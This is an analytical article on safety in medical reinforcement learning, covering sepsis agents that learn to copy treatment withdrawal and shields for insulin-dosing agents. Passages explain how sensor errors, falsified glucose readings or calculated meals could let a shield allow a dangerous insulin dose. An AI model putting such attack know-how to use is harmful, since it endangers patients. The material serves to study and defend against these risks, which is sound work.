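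Decisions to stop treatment can also mislead a network. Fatemi and colleagues count a patient as dead at the last recorded point, including when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. In one of their examples, the family asked for comfort care only and the patient died shortly afterwards. If a hospital always withdraws treatment from a certain kind of patient, every such patient in its records dies, and the network will learn that their state is a dead-end whether or not treatment could have worked.

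An agent that copies doctors can also learn to withdraw treatment. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested for this by setting a patient's recorded lactate to 15 different levels, keeping the other measurements fixed, and noting the dose each agent recommended. Blood lactate rises when the body is under severe stress, and guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment, so a sensible agent should treat more intensively as lactate rises.

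The MedDT agent, which receives earlier doses as input, reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then raised it partway back at extreme levels. The HCT-RL agent, which doesn't receive them, increased treatment steadily by about 10%. Yet MedDT scored better on the standard measures. Its mean squared error in matching the doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value was 65.3, compared with 63.4.

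This test is close to an attack on an agent's observations, and it exposed a fault without putting a patient at risk, but it doesn't establish the cause. Ren and Liao attribute the fault to patients who moved to comfort care, but the data have no labels that identify them. HCT-RL also differs in several other ways, including training that puts 21 times as much weight on copying non-zero doses as on copying zero doses. Raising lactate alone may also create patients unlike any in the records, and the lactate results come from one training run of each agent.

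Some treatments may be missing from the records. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) estimated the effect of fluid policies in MIMIC-III with a method that allows for such hidden actions. On a scale where lower is better, always giving fluids scored 62.1, a rule based on organ failure scored 65.9, and never giving fluids scored 68.6. The paper suggests that accounting for hidden actions can change how policies compare.

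*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to show that agents trained on fixed time steps, such as four hours, can adapt poorly when they must make decisions at irregular times. Standard tests can't detect this weakness if they use records divided into the same steps.

### The insulin control loop

People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose, a controller calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. The next readings reflect earlier doses, meals, exercise and stress.

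Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over the long term, while too much can lower glucose enough to cause coma or death. *GlucOS* (2024), a security design for automated insulin delivery systems, notes that nothing can remove insulin from the body once the pump has delivered it. A controller can correct a low dose by giving more later, but after an overdose it can only stop the pump and prompt the person to eat.

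Researchers reflect this asymmetry in their measures. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard risk index, in which G is glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL):

risk = 10 · [1.509 · ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The target range is 70 to 180. Readings of 50 and 250 have almost the same risk, about 22.5 and 22.4, although 50 is only 20 below the range and 250 is 70 above it.

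### Dosing agents on new patients

Kwon and colleagues built a simulator for type 1 and type 2 diabetes and trained agents with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The agents recommend extra insulin and meals, and the simulated patient doesn't always comply. Each agent trained on one patient and then treated nine others for seven simulated days.

For seven of the eight algorithms, time in the target range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on the new patients. Most of these agents had met the designers' targets of at least 80% time in range and a risk index below 5 when tested on the patient they trained with, but all of them missed both targets on the new patients. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, performed badly on all patients.

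Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient to imitate a shortage of data, so a gap is unsurprising. It still shows that meeting a cost budget in training doesn't protect a patient whose body responds differently.

The researchers then added a shield that forecasts glucose for each of the agent's candidate doses. The shield adapts its forecast to the patient's recent data but leaves the agent's policy unchanged.

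| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Gain from shield, type 1 | Gain from shield, type 2 with pump | Gain from shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

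The paper reports an average gain of 6.08 percentage points for type 1 diabetes, but the eight results in its table average 4.5 points. The higher figure roughly matches the average without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that didn't improve. For type 2 patients without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable under three algorithms, including PPO-Lag and RCPO.

A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose too aggressively, made it drop too low, and then recommended food, which sent it back up. With PCPO, the fixed rules sometimes did better than the predictive shield, because the predictive shield only adjusts the probabilities of the agent's own choices and can't do much to correct a very bad policy.

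*A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) also adds safety mechanisms to a dosing agent, combining guidance before a dose with correction afterwards. The systematic review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes agents that don't need the user to announce meals, including one tested on virtual patients.

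### Withholding one dose

The shield of Kwon and colleagues follows three rules, depending on the current reading:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it recommends sugar and blocks all insulin.
- From 60 to just under 80, it switches the forecast check off.
- At 80 or above, it penalises any dose for which the forecast falls below 80. It also penalises doses that would leave glucose too high.

The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 above the medical limit of 70. Suppose the reading is 120 and the agent proposes three units of insulin. The model predicts that glucose will drop by 55, to 65, so the shield penalises the dose. One unit would lower glucose by only 20, to 100, so the smaller dose passes.

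Now suppose the sensor reads 150 when the true level is still 120. The forecast starts from the latest reading and adds the predicted changes, so its lowest value is 150 − 55 = 95. The shield allows the three-unit dose, and the patient's real glucose falls to 65. The agent also receives the 150 reading, which may lead it to propose an even larger dose.

If the predicted change is correct and the sensor reads too high by e, the shield can allow real glucose to fall to 80 − e. An error above 10 exceeds the margin, and an error above 26 can let glucose fall below 54, the threshold for severe low blood sugar. If the sensor reads too low, the shield may withhold insulin that the patient needs.

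The emergency rule depends on the sensor reading, not the forecast. If the true glucose level is 55 and the sensor reads 85, the shield won't recommend sugar.

Kwon and colleagues prove that a dose allowed by the shield keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with probability at least 1 − α, if the forecast is too high by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most α. Their model's average error over two hours was 2.8 mg/dL, but an average doesn't show how often the forecast is too high by more than 10. The theorem also doesn't cover penalised doses, which the agent can still choose because the shield only makes them less likely.

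The range where the check is off is a more serious gap. Kwon and colleagues switched it off there because small amounts of noise made the shield repeatedly recommend sugar. But a blood sugar of 65 mg/dL is already low, and with the check off, only the agent's own policy prevents another dose of insulin.

### Attacks on sensor readings

An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) studies a system in which a network forecasts glucose, a phone app calculates the dose and the patient approves it. The attacker alters the sensor readings so that the network predicts high glucose when the patient's level is low or normal.

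In a related attack, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) restricts the false readings to 125–499 mg/dL before a meal and 180–499 after one. The upper limit is the highest value in a dataset of real patients, so a simple check for impossible readings wouldn't stop the attack.

Both attacks target a forecasting network, not a reinforcement learning agent, and neither uses an explanation of an agent to choose when to attack. Their results therefore don't show how badly a dosing agent would fail. But the predictive shield relies on a similar kind of network, so adding it to an agent gives an attacker another target.

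An attacker may not need access to the electronics. *GlucOS* describes an attacker serving someone food with calculated amounts of carbohydrate, for instance at a restaurant, to influence the glucose readings and the insulin commands that follow. A second sensor's readings would match the first's, because both would be correct.

### What a dosing explanation explains

Taku and colleagues trained a dosing agent on records of 12 people with type 1 diabetes. They explained it with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction.

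In one LIME example, the predicted glucose level was 148.7 mg/dL. A meal's carbohydrates added 8.3 to the prediction, and the insulin dose added 2.9. Insulin lowers glucose, so its positive contribution looks wrong. Taku and colleagues suggest that the dose came at the wrong time or had not taken effect yet. The network may also have learned that people take more insulin with larger meals, much as doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients. The positive sign would give a developer good reason to investigate, but relying on it to set a dose could cause harm.

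The explanations are also about predicted glucose, so they don't show why the agent preferred one dose to another, which a doctor checking the agent would want to know. Explaining the difference between the Q-values of two doses would show this more directly.

The reported 64.1% of time in range isn't a result for patients treated by the agent. Taku and colleagues give a similar figure, 62.1%, for an ordinary forecasting network that doesn't choose doses. They trained the agent for only 10 episodes and recommend at least 300 for future work. They didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone find a fault or choose a safer dose.

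### Evidence from people

The closest clinical evidence comes from a small randomised trial described in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review of automated systems. Each participant used both a neural-network controller and an established controller that plans doses with a model of the body. Glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with the neural network and 87.5% with the established controller. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.9% of the time with the neural network and 1.8% with the established controller. The neural network needed a sixth as much computation as the established controller.

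This suggests that a neural network can deliver insulin about as well as an established method under trial conditions. But the review doesn't describe the controller as a reinforcement learning agent, and the trial didn't test an explanation or a shield. This evidence also doesn't show whether any approved insulin device uses reinforcement learning.
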